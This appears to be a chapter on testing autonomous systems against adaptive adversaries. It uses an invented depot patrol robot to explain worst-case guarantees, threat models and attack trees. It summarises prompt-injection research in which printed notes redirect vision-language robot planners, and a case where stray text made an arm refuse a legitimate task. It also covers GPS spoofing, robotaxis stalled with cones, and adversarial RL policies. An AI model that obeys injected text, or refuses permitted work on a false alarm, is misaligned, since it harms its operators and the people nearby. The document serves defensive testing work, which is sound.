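On this evidence, low coverage is a good reason to keep testing, but high coverage does little to justify stopping. A count is most useful when someone reads the list of missing cases, as Mühlenstädt and Bause did when they found that their simulation had almost no vehicles leaving the lane ahead at intersections. The depot's list has 424 missing triples, including darkness, fog and dense stacks. Both the owner and a burglar would learn more from that list than from the 42 percent figure.

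## What changes when the opponent adapts?

An adaptive adversary observes the system and chooses his actions based on what he learns. The system's average performance no longer predicts how well it will do, because the adversary decides which situations occur. Tests can still measure how the system performs in a given situation, but its owner now needs to know how it performs in the situation that suits the adversary best.

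### From the average to the worst case

Let s be the robot's strategy, meaning its software together with its patrol plan. Let D(s, x) be the probability that it detects and correctly reports an intruder in scenario x. If scenarios occur with the fixed probabilities p(x) of the operational profile, then

average detection = Σ p(x) · D(s, x)

Random sampling and importance sampling both estimate this average. They assume that p stays the same whatever s is, which is true of rain.

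An adaptive adversary has a strategy of his own, a, which is a rule for acting on what he has seen. One such rule is to cross in the east on the first dark, foggy night with dense stacks and to stay at home otherwise. If A is the set of all strategies open to him, and D(s, a) is the robot's chance of detecting him when he follows a, the owner can count only on

guaranteed detection = the minimum of D(s, a) over all a in A

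The strategy that produces this minimum is the opponent's best response to s. If the opponent can bring about every scenario in the profile, by waiting if necessary, the guarantee is never higher than the average and is usually much lower.

Suppose the robot in the invented depot detects 99 percent of intruders in 95 percent of its 1,296 combinations and only 20 percent in the other 65 or so. If all combinations count equally, it detects 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 95 percent of intruders. But if an intruder waits for a weak combination, the chance of detection is only 20 percent.

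The intruder can choose the fence sector and how many friends to bring, but he can't choose the weather. If the weak combination includes fog, and fog comes one night in fifty, he waits fifty nights on average. The rarity of fog delays him but doesn't protect the depot. It also makes the robot look better than it is, because if the weak combinations account for only 1 percent of operating hours, the average detection rate rises to 98 percent, while an intruder who waits for one of them still faces only a 20 percent chance of detection.

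The intruder must also know which combinations are weak. Suppose he obtains a copy of the detection software and tries combinations at random in a simulator. The chance that n tries include at least one weak combination is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 90 percent at n = 45. He may not recognise a weak combination at once, since the robot also misses 1 percent of intruders in the others. But a miss is eighty times as likely in a weak combination. After one miss, there is an 81 percent chance that the combination is weak, and after a second miss in the same combination, the chance is 99.7 percent.

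### The patrol game

The intruder may not need a copy if the robot's patrols are predictable. Suppose that the robot can patrol only one side of the depot at a time, and that the intruder crosses either in the north or in the south. Testers have measured the chance of detection in all four cases:

| | Intruder crosses north | Intruder crosses south |
|---|---|---|
| Robot patrols north | 0.9 | 0.2 |
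| Robot patrols south | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the robot always patrols north, anyone who has watched it for a week will cross in the south, so the plan guarantees only 0.20. Always patrolling south guarantees 0.40. The owner can do better by having the robot choose at random each night. If it patrols north with probability q, the chances of detection are

- 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.5q if the intruder crosses north
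- 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q if he crosses south

Raising q improves detection at one crossing and reduces it at the other, so the guaranteed detection rate is highest when the two rates are equal. That happens at q = 0.4/1.1, or about 36 percent, and gives a detection rate of 0.58 wherever the intruder crosses. No other plan guarantees more, because an intruder who crosses north with 55 percent probability limits every patrol plan to that rate.

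Exploitability is the difference between this best possible guarantee and the guarantee of the plan in use. For always patrolling north, it is 0.58 − 0.20 = 0.38. The next table compares four plans and adds the result that each would achieve if nine out of ten intruders crossed in the north, as the depot's invented records show for past years:

| Robot's plan | Average on past records | Guarantee | Exploitability |
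|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Always south | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| North half the time | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| North 36% of the time | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

An owner who relies on the records will always send the robot north and expect to catch 83 percent of intruders. Once intruders notice, they move south and the rate falls to 20 percent. The records were accurate, but they described how intruders behaved before the robot adopted this plan. The system's behaviour changes the operational profile, so no past sample can give the right value of p.

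If intruders never adapt, the 36 percent plan catches 58 percent of them, while always patrolling north catches 83 percent. Alwaysernating between the two is unnecessary if the owner puts the chance that they adapt below about 39 percent, because always patrolling north is then better on average. An estimate that low might be reasonable for teenagers looking for a shortcut, but not for thieves who know what is in the warehouse.

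The result also depends on what the intruder can see. The 0.58 figure assumes that he knows how often the robot patrols north but not where it is tonight. If he can see the robot through the fence before he climbs, he always picks the other side, and the 36 percent plan's detection probability falls to 0.33. The best plan is then to stay in the south, which guarantees 0.40. A guarantee is therefore incomplete unless it comes with the assumptions about what the opponent knows.

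### Actions that nobody listed

The patrol game has two columns because its designer assumed that intruders cross either in the north or in the south. Suppose a thief finds a third option. An accomplice rattles the west gate, the robot goes to investigate, and it then detects the thief with a probability of only 0.1, whatever its patrol plan. Every plan's guaranteed detection probability is now at most 0.1, including that of the plan that was optimal in the two-column game.

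By contrast, if one in a hundred past intruders had used this trick, the average for always patrolling north would drop only from 0.83 to 0.82. Forgetting a rare condition usually has little effect on an average, but a guarantee can become worthless if it leaves out an action, since the opponent may use that action every time.

The list of actions an adversary might take has no natural end. Testers can use a taxonomy to work through light, weather and ground conditions, but people can invent new ways to defeat the robot. Some US Marines got past a person-detecting system by somersaulting or hiding under a cardboard box. A Good-Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new method doesn't help here, because it relies on past behavior and thieves can change their methods.

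Excluding crawling intruders from the claim, as a restrictive ODD excludes hail, wouldn't help the owner much either. The claim would be correct, but a thief who learned of the exclusion would know to crawl.

### One weakness, many intrusions

An intruder who finds a weakness can exploit it again, sell it or tell friends about it, whereas nobody learns from an accidental failure how to cause the next one.

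Suppose the robot detects 95 percent of intruders on average across all combinations of conditions. If ten intruders arrive under random combinations, it will miss an average of 0.5 of them. If all ten use a weak combination, in which the robot detects only 20 percent of intruders, it will miss an average of eight. Someone who keeps returning under that weak combination will get in four times on average before the robot detects him. Researchers who attacked strong Go programs found a similar pattern, in which one kind of trick won game after game.

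Using the same robot at many sites makes this worse. If a hundred depots each have one intruder in random conditions, the robots miss about five. But all hundred robots run the same software and have the same weak combinations, so if the intruders share what one of them has learned, the robots miss about eighty. An insurer who treated the depots as independent risks would greatly underestimate the losses in a bad year.

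Repeated use of a weakness also gives the owner a chance to notice it. Each attempt in a weak combination still has a 20 percent chance of raising the alarm, and the recording may show what the robot nearly missed. The robot fails every time in the blind spot described at the start, so the owner's first sign of that problem may be missing stock.

### Why evidence ages

Last year's results may no longer apply even if the software hasn't changed. The measured chances in the patrol game remain correct for each pairing of patrol and crossing, but intruders learn which pairings to seek. A run of 299 detected intrusions can therefore be poor evidence about next year's intruders, even if it is good evidence about last year's.

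In war, opponents can adapt quickly. Sofia and colleagues report that in Ukraine the ability to change software rapidly can influence battlefield results within months, while armed forces have traditionally taken 10 to 20 years to buy a system. They also warn that conditions in use can differ from those in field tests, which can undermine an assurance argument based on testing alone.

Time is a poor measure of exposure when failures depend on an opponent. Reliability engineers calculate the probability that a system runs for a given time without failing. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort, so that security is the probability that a system withstands a given amount of effort. If nobody tries to enter a depot for a year, its operating time increases, but the year provides no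 evidence of its security because no attacker has spent any effort.

For the intruder with the copied software, one rehearsal can serve as the unit of effort. He needs 20 tries on average to reach a weak combination, and 45 for a 90 percent chance. Now suppose the developers repair half of the weak combinations:

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection | 95% | 97% |
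| Detection in a weak combination | 20% | 20% |
| Tries for a 90% chance of reaching one | 45 | 91 |

The average hardly changes and the worst case doesn't change at all, but the intruder has to do twice as much work. Effort reflects this progress better than the other two measures, but it is harder to measure than time because it combines hours, money, skill and equipment. The required effort can also disappear suddenly, because an intruder who reads about the weak combination online needs no rehearsals.

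### Safety standards and security standards

The car industry handles accidents and attacks in separate standards. ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality, excludes from its scope cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It directs engineers to work out what an attacker could do and rate how feasible each attack is. One rating method considers the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, which is close to what Littlewood and his colleagues meant by effort.

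The division makes sense because safety engineers need to know how often fog and glare occur, while security engineers need to know who might attack and how much money and effort it would take. But both approaches can leave out an intruder who hides behind pallets in fog. He has hacked nothing, so a security analysis that begins with the robot's electronics may not find him. A safety engineer would recognise fog and pallets as triggering conditions, but might accept the risk because they rarely coincide. Neither standard was written for patrol robots, and an owner who used both would still have to add the case of a thief who waits for fog.

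The two kinds of engineering can also conflict. Sofia and colleagues note that classical safety engineers prefer a system to stop when conditions leave its tested range, whereas in defence stopping can itself be a mission failure. At the depot, a robot that halts whenever its camera image looks unfamiliar is less likely to run into a worker, but an intruder who learns that it does this can stop it with a smoke canister.

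### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that autonomous weapons will work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Pentagon's director of operational testing must also consider potential enemy action when judging whether the tests were good enough.

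The directive groups accidents and attacks together, whereas the car standards separate them. Its definition of "failure" includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures as well as human error, malfunctions and coding mistakes (Human Rights Watch, 2023). By this definition, a missile that follows a decoy has failed even if every part worked as designed. However, the directive refers engineers to one document for system safety and another for cybersecurity, so the division returns in the more detailed guidance.

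The policy also accounts for test evidence becoming outdated. Certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A modified version needs new approval if the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered before. Read literally, this rule applies only to modified weapons, so a new enemy tactic against an unchanged weapon might not trigger it. A separate rule covers that case by requiring the armed services to watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing.

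The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover a machine like the depot robot even if the army owned the depot. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends applying the directive's principles to all of them anyway. But the guidebook's excerpt of the testing rules omits the sentence about adaptive adversaries, which is in another part of the directive. A tester who works from the excerpt will find cyber testing and monitoring for interference, but no instruction to test against an opponent who changes tactics.

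The Department of Defense's manual for the final stages of testing, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires testing to continue while a system is in service. It lists adversarial attacks among the conditions under which testers may evaluate an AI model. It also calls for a growing set of test data that developers never see. Keeping the data hidden prevents developers from tuning a model to the test, but the examples are fixed and don't respond to what the model does, however many are added. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

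Monitoring is easier to require than to carry out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the U.S. Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials who each worked on a military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, if nobody monitors a system in use, its owner may not notice when opponents have learned to get around it.

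The directive is due for revision. The Cipher Brief reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries can now do. He expected such policies to change more often. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The memorandum gives the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and orders a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to have become public since.

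### Is the worst case too much to ask?

The wording of the Department of Defense directive has become less strict. In the 2012 version, the department wrote that its measures "will ensure" that the weapons work against adaptive adversaries, and set no limit on the countermeasures. The 2023 version requires only sufficient confidence that the weapons will work, and only against realistic and practicable countermeasures. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, calls the change from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement.

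A scenario-based standard is weaker than a guarantee of success against an opponent who may do anything, but no finite number of tests can establish that guarantee. The same objection applies to worst-case standards in general. A gang with a lorry, a radio jammer and an accomplice in the guardroom will defeat any patrol robot, so the guaranteed performance of every robot on the market is close to zero. A buyer cannot use such a measure to tell the best product from the worst, and might as well return to averages.

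Against this objection, adversaries have only so much time, money, skill and willingness to risk arrest. If the set A contains only what a particular kind of opponent could realistically do, the minimum over A is no longer zero and can distinguish a good robot from a bad one. But someone has to decide what is realistic. The 2023 wording leaves this open, just as it gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. An owner under commercial pressure will be tempted to assume that a thief would make little effort.

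Averages remain useful for everything that doesn't adapt. The depot's owner could report an average for false alarms caused by foxes and a guarantee that covers thieves of a stated kind. The Department's guidebook similarly concludes from an international declaration on military AI, endorsed by 58 countries, that testers should examine a system's most dangerous uses as well as its most common ones.

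The owner can also change what the opponent can do. In the patrol game, the robot's guarantee is 0.40 against an intruder who sees it before he climbs, compared with 0.58 against one who knows only how often it patrols each side. Solid fence panels would hide the robot and raise the guarantee by 18 percentage points, provided the robot then switches to the 36 percent plan.

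## How can an adversary be described well enough to test against?

Testers can describe an adversary in a threat model, which lists the adversary's goals, knowledge of the system, access, budget, available time and concern about being caught. Just as the operational design domain (ODD) limits the conditions covered by the owner's claims about the system, the threat model limits the opponents covered.

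For a thief at the invented depot, the entries might look like this:

| Element | The thief | What it changes in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the warehouse unreported | The robot fails if no correct alarm arrives in time |
| Knowledge | Patrol habits, but not the software | The tester playing him may watch the robot first |
| Access | The public road outside the fence | Nobody touches the robot beforehand |
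| Resources | A van, simple tools, one accomplice | One or two people take part |
| Time | Three weeks | The tester gets three weeks of patrols to study |
| Tolerance of being caught | Low | He gives up if the robot turns towards him |

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a study of misleading signs shown to drones and robotic vehicles, is an unusually clear published example of how to describe an adversary. Its attacker wants to divert the vehicle, make it do something unsafe or end its mission. He can put a sign in front of the camera, but he can't touch the vehicle or break into its computers. He knows the vehicle's task and standing instructions, and he can query the same AI model it uses but can't see the model's internal workings. However, the threat model sets no deadline or budget, so he is hard to compare with an opponent who has only one weekend.

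A threat model defines the set A of strategies behind the robot's guaranteed detection rate:

A = { a : cᵢ(a) ≤ bᵢ for every i }

Here cᵢ(a) is the amount of item i, such as days of preparation, that strategy a requires, and bᵢ is the amount the opponent has. Increasing any bᵢ can only add strategies, so it can't raise the guarantee. A guarantee against a strong opponent therefore also holds against a weaker one with the same goal. But many opponents can't be ranked this way. For example, the owner has to test against both a dismissed guard who knows the alarm routine but has no special equipment and a gang that may have a radio jammer but know nothing about the routine.

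*SecODD* (2026) adapts the ODD for software agents that defend computer networks, and lists the assets, time periods, data and defensive responses an agent is authorised for. These limits cover only the defender, so an owner would still need a separate description of the attacker.

### From the description to a list of tests

In cars, this work usually follows ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists the steps. Engineers identify what needs protecting and how someone could compromise it, rate the harm, trace the possible attack paths and rate how feasible each one is. They combine harm and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

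Engineers can trace the paths in two directions, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). They can start from a threat and work out how someone could bring it about, or start from known weaknesses and work out what threats they could lead to. At the depot, one analyst might start with an unreported intruder in the warehouse and another with the weak radio link behind the stacks.

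An attack tree puts the paths into one diagram. The attacker's goal is at the root, and each branch is a way of achieving it. At an "or" junction the attacker needs only one of the branches, and at an "and" junction he needs all of them. With invented scores on the standard's five ratings of effort, where a higher number means a harder attack, four paths at the depot compare as follows:

| Path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total |
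|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accomplice draws the robot away | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| False alarms until the guard ignores them | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Crossing behind the stacks in fog | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Blocking the alarm's radio link | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) rates a threat by its easiest path, which here scores 5. If the owner closes that path completely, the score rises only to 8, because the thief can still use the false alarms. The testers also turn each path into a functional scenario, then add ranges, fixed values and an oracle as before.

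The five ratings leave out the risk of being caught. This risk may not matter much to someone who takes a car's electronics apart in his own garage, but it matters a lot in a guarded yard. Adding the scores also treats the five requirements as interchangeable. Blocking the radio link has the highest total, yet it may be the easiest attack for a gang that already owns a jammer. Comparing each requirement with what a particular opponent has, as in the formula for A, avoids this mistake.

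System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), introduced earlier for hazards, can also find attacks if the analysts ask who might cause a failure on purpose. In the earlier example, the guard learned to ignore the alarm after ten foxes set it off. A thief could set off ten false alarms to get the same result. The Department of Defense includes security losses among the possible starting points for STPA and describes its use on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. After the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight tests, a team using STPA found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. The case shows that STPA can find safety problems that other reviews miss, but not that it can find attacks. The results also depend heavily on the analysts' skill, and STPA doesn't estimate how likely a failure or attack is.

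Analysts can also start from catalogues of known attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains two large ones. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI, such as tampering with training data. Both list tactics, which are attackers' intermediate goals, and the techniques used to achieve them. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) extracted 14 tactics and 52 techniques from ATLAS, and 14 tactics and 188 techniques from the enterprise part of ATT&CK.

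*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends combining the two in one exercise, since an attack on an AI model often begins or ends in an ordinary computer. At the depot, a tester might combine a break-in to the guardroom's network with tampering with the detector's training images. An accomplice who rattles the west gate does not directly attack a computer or an AI model, so the testers must take that action from the attack tree.

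Testers need intelligence on actual opponents to work out which techniques a particular owner should fear most, because a catalogue doesn't include that information. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) ranks 333 ATT&CK techniques for hospitals. A technique enters the top tier if at least ten recorded entities use it, or at least six if it is hard to detect. Techniques linked to certain vulnerabilities that ransomware gangs exploit enter the top tier regardless of the count. The depot's owner could make a similar list from police reports and insurance claims.

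Such a ranking describes past attacks, and opponents may choose a technique because few defenders expect it. Military testers have even less information. The Department warns that no data exist on how adversaries would behave in a future conflict, and that rival states hide their plans and deliberately mislead observers. Intelligence is therefore more useful for deciding which tests to run first than for deciding which to leave out.

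CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly including shared models of adversaries. Shared models would make it harder for a contractor to choose a weak opponent. But a contractor who knows the shared opponent can tune a product to beat it, so some tests should use opponents that the contractor hasn't seen.

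### What adversaries do to autonomous systems

Adversaries can deceive an autonomous system's sensors, jam or spoof its navigation and communications, corrupt its data or instructions, exploit its predictable behaviour, or take advantage of its caution. A single attack may belong to several of these classes.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports a trial of sensor deception on a real robot arm told to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without an attack, but in only 5 of 20 with a visual pattern in view that confuses its AI model. A defence that compares the camera image with the arm's own position readings detected all 20 attacks, and the arm completed the task in 16 of them. The trial covered only one task, and the attack came from earlier work, so an opponent who knows about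 the defence might do better.

Jamming drowns out a radio signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. In June 2012, a team led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a hovering drone in an authorised test in New Mexico. The drone behaved as if it were rising and descended to compensate, and a safety pilot had to take over to keep it from hitting the ground. Jamming is often easier to notice because the signal disappears. The depot robot could therefore send a regular "all is well" message, so the guard would notice if the messages stopped. Sofia and colleagues propose pilot projects for jamming-resistant military communications in 2026 and 2027, alongside the first adversarial tests.

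Data and instructions have become easier to corrupt now that some robots use AI models that can read text. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) gave three such models photographs of a table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets, and asked them to plan a robot arm's next move. A printed note on the table was designed to change the plan. It succeeded in 27.0 percent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never caused these errors. When software covered the text before the models saw the photographs, none of the 5,400 attacks succeeded.

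These trials used photographs rather than a moving robot, and all three models are several generations old. The 1,800 attack trials per model cover only 180 different situations, each repeated ten times. But Burbano and colleagues report that their misleading signs succeeded at least 87 percent of the time on a real robotic vehicle.

Covering all text prevents the attack, but it also hides shelf labels and warnings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. The arm moved a toy despite a handwritten note saying that its paint was still wet. In another demonstration, a few irrelevant words in a nearby artwork made the arm raise a false safety alert and refuse a legitimate task. The researchers' own filter handled both cases correctly. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often either error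 occurs.

The false alert is one way to turn a system's caution against it. The best-known case happened in San Francisco in the summer of 2023, when activists from Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), a car would turn on its flashing lights and stay put until someone removed the cone. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reports that a technician had to reset the car in person. The group did this dozens of times within a few months.

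The attack took very little effort. Mission Local (2023) followed four activists on bicycles on the evening of 8 July. They met at about 9:30 and reached their third and last target at 10:40. This attack would score close to zero on the standard's five ratings because it requires no expertise, no inside knowledge and only a common piece of street equipment.

Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, quotes Cruise as saying that the cones had little impact on its fleet. That is plausible, because Cruise was running about 100 cars by day and 300 by night. But an average over the whole fleet doesn't show how easily anyone could stop a particular car. Stopping is also a sensible response to an unfamiliar object on the bonnet, because a car that drove off with its view partly blocked could do more harm. Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California,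 Irvine, told KQED that developers make driving software very conservative because a safety violation would be serious. He had studied open-source software, not Waymo's or Cruise's, and neither company explained why the cones worked.

Once people know that a driverless car will stop and stay put, they can use it as a barrier. The activist group Safe Street Rebel claimed in a post of 23 July 2023, reproduced by KSL TV, that two stalled Cruise cars at opposite ends of a block had trapped the drivers between them. The Department of Defense expects predictability to be a weakness in war too. Its guidebook suggests that systems which learn during use could have a significant advantage over static ones that respond predictably to an enemy, although every change they make also makes earlier test results out of date.

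### Three intruders at the depot

The owner can combine the threat model with the ODD by dividing the depot's six factors into those the intruder chooses and those he has to wait for. The intruder chooses the fence sector, the ground and the number of people, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 options. He has to wait for the right light, weather and clutter, which gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 conditions. Together these give the same 1,296 combinations as before.

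The factors that he chooses don't need separate cells in the test plan, because he will pick whatever suits him best. With three types of intruder, the plan therefore has 3 × 36 = 108 cells. These are nine of them:

| Intruder | Daylight, clear, empty yard | Dusk, rain, scattered pallets | Darkness, fog, dense stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager taking a shortcut | Runs straight across | Runs straight across | Runs straight across |
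| Thief who has watched for three weeks | Stays at home | Crosses just after the robot has passed | Crawls in while an accomplice distracts the robot |
| Gang with a copy of the detection software | Dresses as yard workers | Uses a route rehearsed in simulation | Uses the weakest combination found in simulation |

The cell for the thief in darkness, fog and dense stacks counts as covered when testers have had everything the threat model gives him, including three weeks of patrols to study and an accomplice. They must have tried every class of attack within his means and chosen the approach that the robot detected least often. They must then have repeated that approach in enough new trials to state a detection rate. The earlier trials don't count towards the rate, because an approach can seem hardest to detect by luck.

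If the robot detects the thief in all 59 new trials, the owner can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses him less than 5 percent of the time when he uses this approach. As with the 299-test rule, the trials must be independent. A cell can also be covered if the robot does badly. If it detects the thief in only 12 of 59 trials, the owner has learnt that the robot handles this approach poorly and should repair it.

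The empty-handed entry, "stays at home", is an assumption about how willing the thief is to risk being caught, and a few cheap daylight tests would show what happens if it is wrong. The division between conditions the thief chooses and conditions the thief waits for can also be wrong, since a thief with a smoke canister can reduce visibility without waiting for fog.

### What if the description is wrong?

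Unlike an open-ended list of possible attacks, a catalogue has a total, so the owner can make claims that others can check, such as "We have tested 40 of 52 known techniques." But the total includes only known techniques. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, and *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes five kinds of attack on AI that ATLAS did not contain.

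The denominator of a coverage percentage also grows as catalogues add techniques. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that ATLAS added 19 in spring 2025. If a catalogue listed 52 techniques and a team had tested them all, adding 19 would cut its coverage from 100 to 73 percent, even though neither the system nor the tests had changed. Another catalogue may divide the same attacks differently. *SoK* (2026) classifies prompt injections (instructions an attacker slips into what an AI model reads) and excludes many ATLAS techniques because they concern the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. A coverage percentage therefore means little without the catalogue's name and version.

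Even a tested technique may be mostly unexplored. In the experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues, notes that looked like ordinary labels never fooled any of the models. Notes that claimed some authority succeeded in 57 to 80 percent of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers worded the robot's task. A tester who had tried only the labels could have marked "misleading text" as covered and reported no failures. The arrangement of the table made little difference, but attacks on Gemini succeeded 41 percent of the time when the task included an explicit sorting rule, compared with 21 percent when it was a simple command. Testing many more table layouts would have raised a coverage figure without revealing the effect of the task's wording.

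The assumed limits on an adversary can also be wrong. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the assumptions behind adversarial tests may not fully represent real threats. Even the attacker's goal is easy to misjudge. An analyst in 2022 might have listed people who wanted to steal a robotaxi, crash it or follow a passenger, but missed the activists who put cones on robotaxis because, according to one organiser, they wanted "a funny image that could captivate people".

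These are good reasons to distrust a threat model, but tests run without one still make assumptions about the adversary. If nobody has described the intruder in a set of staged intrusions, his abilities are probably those of whoever was available to play him. Writing down the intruder's assumed limits lets other people dispute them. For example, a guard can point out that thieves in the area have jammers, and the owner can add jammers to the next round of tests.

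The owner can also calculate how much each assumption matters. In the patrol game, letting the thief see the robot before he climbed cut the best plan's guarantee from 58 to 33 percent. The assumption that he can't see through the fence is therefore worth checking on site, while one that changes the result by one percentage point is less urgent.

ISO/SAE 21434 provides a way to keep such assumptions under review. When a company retains a risk because of an assumption, it records its reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* notes can be monitored. The depot's owner might record that ordinary thieves have no copy of the detection software and name an event that would refute this, such as the theft of a robot of the same model from any site. After such a theft, the owner has to change the threat model to give the ordinary thief the same knowledge as the gang, and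 then retest the thief's row of the table.

Monitoring works only if someone notices the event, and the owner may not notice when a gang copies the software without stealing a robot. The owner can allow for this by testing some cells against an opponent one step stronger than expected. For the ordinary thief, that could mean assuming he has had a few days with the software in a simulator, even though nobody believes he has it.

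## How do automated opponents search for weaknesses?

A threat model describes what a thief could do, and testers must then find which of those actions works best. Software can do much of this search. Testers put a copy of the system into a simulator, let a learning program play the adversary thousands or millions of times, and keep the strategy that beats the system most often. The program doesn't need a list of known tricks, so it can find weaknesses that no expert thought of.

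### Training a best response

Testers first freeze the system under test, so that its software and settings stay the same throughout the search. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, explain why this helps. Two players who both keep learning are hard to analyse, but once one of them stops, it becomes part of the other's surroundings, like the height of the fence. The opponent then has an ordinary reinforcement learning task, which is to find actions that maximise

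r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less.

At the invented depot, a simulated intruder could receive one point for reaching the warehouse unreported and none otherwise. It starts by moving at random and almost always fails. After each success, the algorithm makes the moves that led to it more likely. After many thousands of attempts, the intruder may wait for the robot to pass and crawl in behind it instead of wandering. Adaptive stress testing uses the same kind of learning but also rewards probable events. A thief's actions have no fixed probabilities, so here the reward depends only on whether he achieves his goal.

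Training produces some strategy â, which may not be the most damaging one. The result is therefore only a lower bound:

exploitability ≥ v − D(s, â)

Here v is the highest detection rate any plan can guarantee, and D(s, â) is the robot's measured detection rate against the trained intruder. In the patrol game, v is 0.58 and the exploitability of always patrolling north is 0.38. If training stops early, when the intruder still crosses in the north half the time, the robot detects it with probability 0.55, which shows only that the exploitability is at least 0.03. With more training, the intruder crosses in the south nine times out of ten, detection falls to 0.27, and the lower bound rises to 0.31. Both bounds are correct, but the first is so far below the true value that it is almost useless, and the owner can't tell this from the result.

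Playing more games against a trained opponent gives a more precise estimate of what that opponent wins, but doesn't show how much a better one would win. *DREAM* (2020), a study of poker software, ran a million hands against a trained opponent and reached a 95 percent confidence interval of five thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per game. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) notes the same limitation in its tests of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game liar's poker. Trained opponents gained only about 0.25 units a round against Solly's later versions. Solly may have become harder to beat, or its remaining weaknesses may have become harder for this kind of opponent to find.

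Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, made the opponent stronger by combining learning with search, which means looking several moves ahead. In games small enough for a computer to calculate exactly how exploitable a player is, their estimate converged to the exact value. The estimate can't be checked this way in large games, but the method did learn to exploit a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games.

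### A blocker that never stands up

Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against simulated humanoid robots. Other researchers had already trained these robots against older versions of their opponents, which should have prepared them for a wide range of play. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The original blocker won 47 percent of the time, and the new one won 86 percent. The new blocker won by falling to the ground in a contorted position, after which the runner usually fell over without being touched.

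To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner:

| | Original blocker wins | New opponent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner can't see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

The runner needs to see a normal blocker, but it does far better against the new opponent when that opponent is hidden from it. So the new opponent wins because of what the runner sees, not by getting in the way. Its strange posture doesn't explain the result either, since opponents that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 percent of these games. Random testing with unusual postures would probably have missed the weakness.

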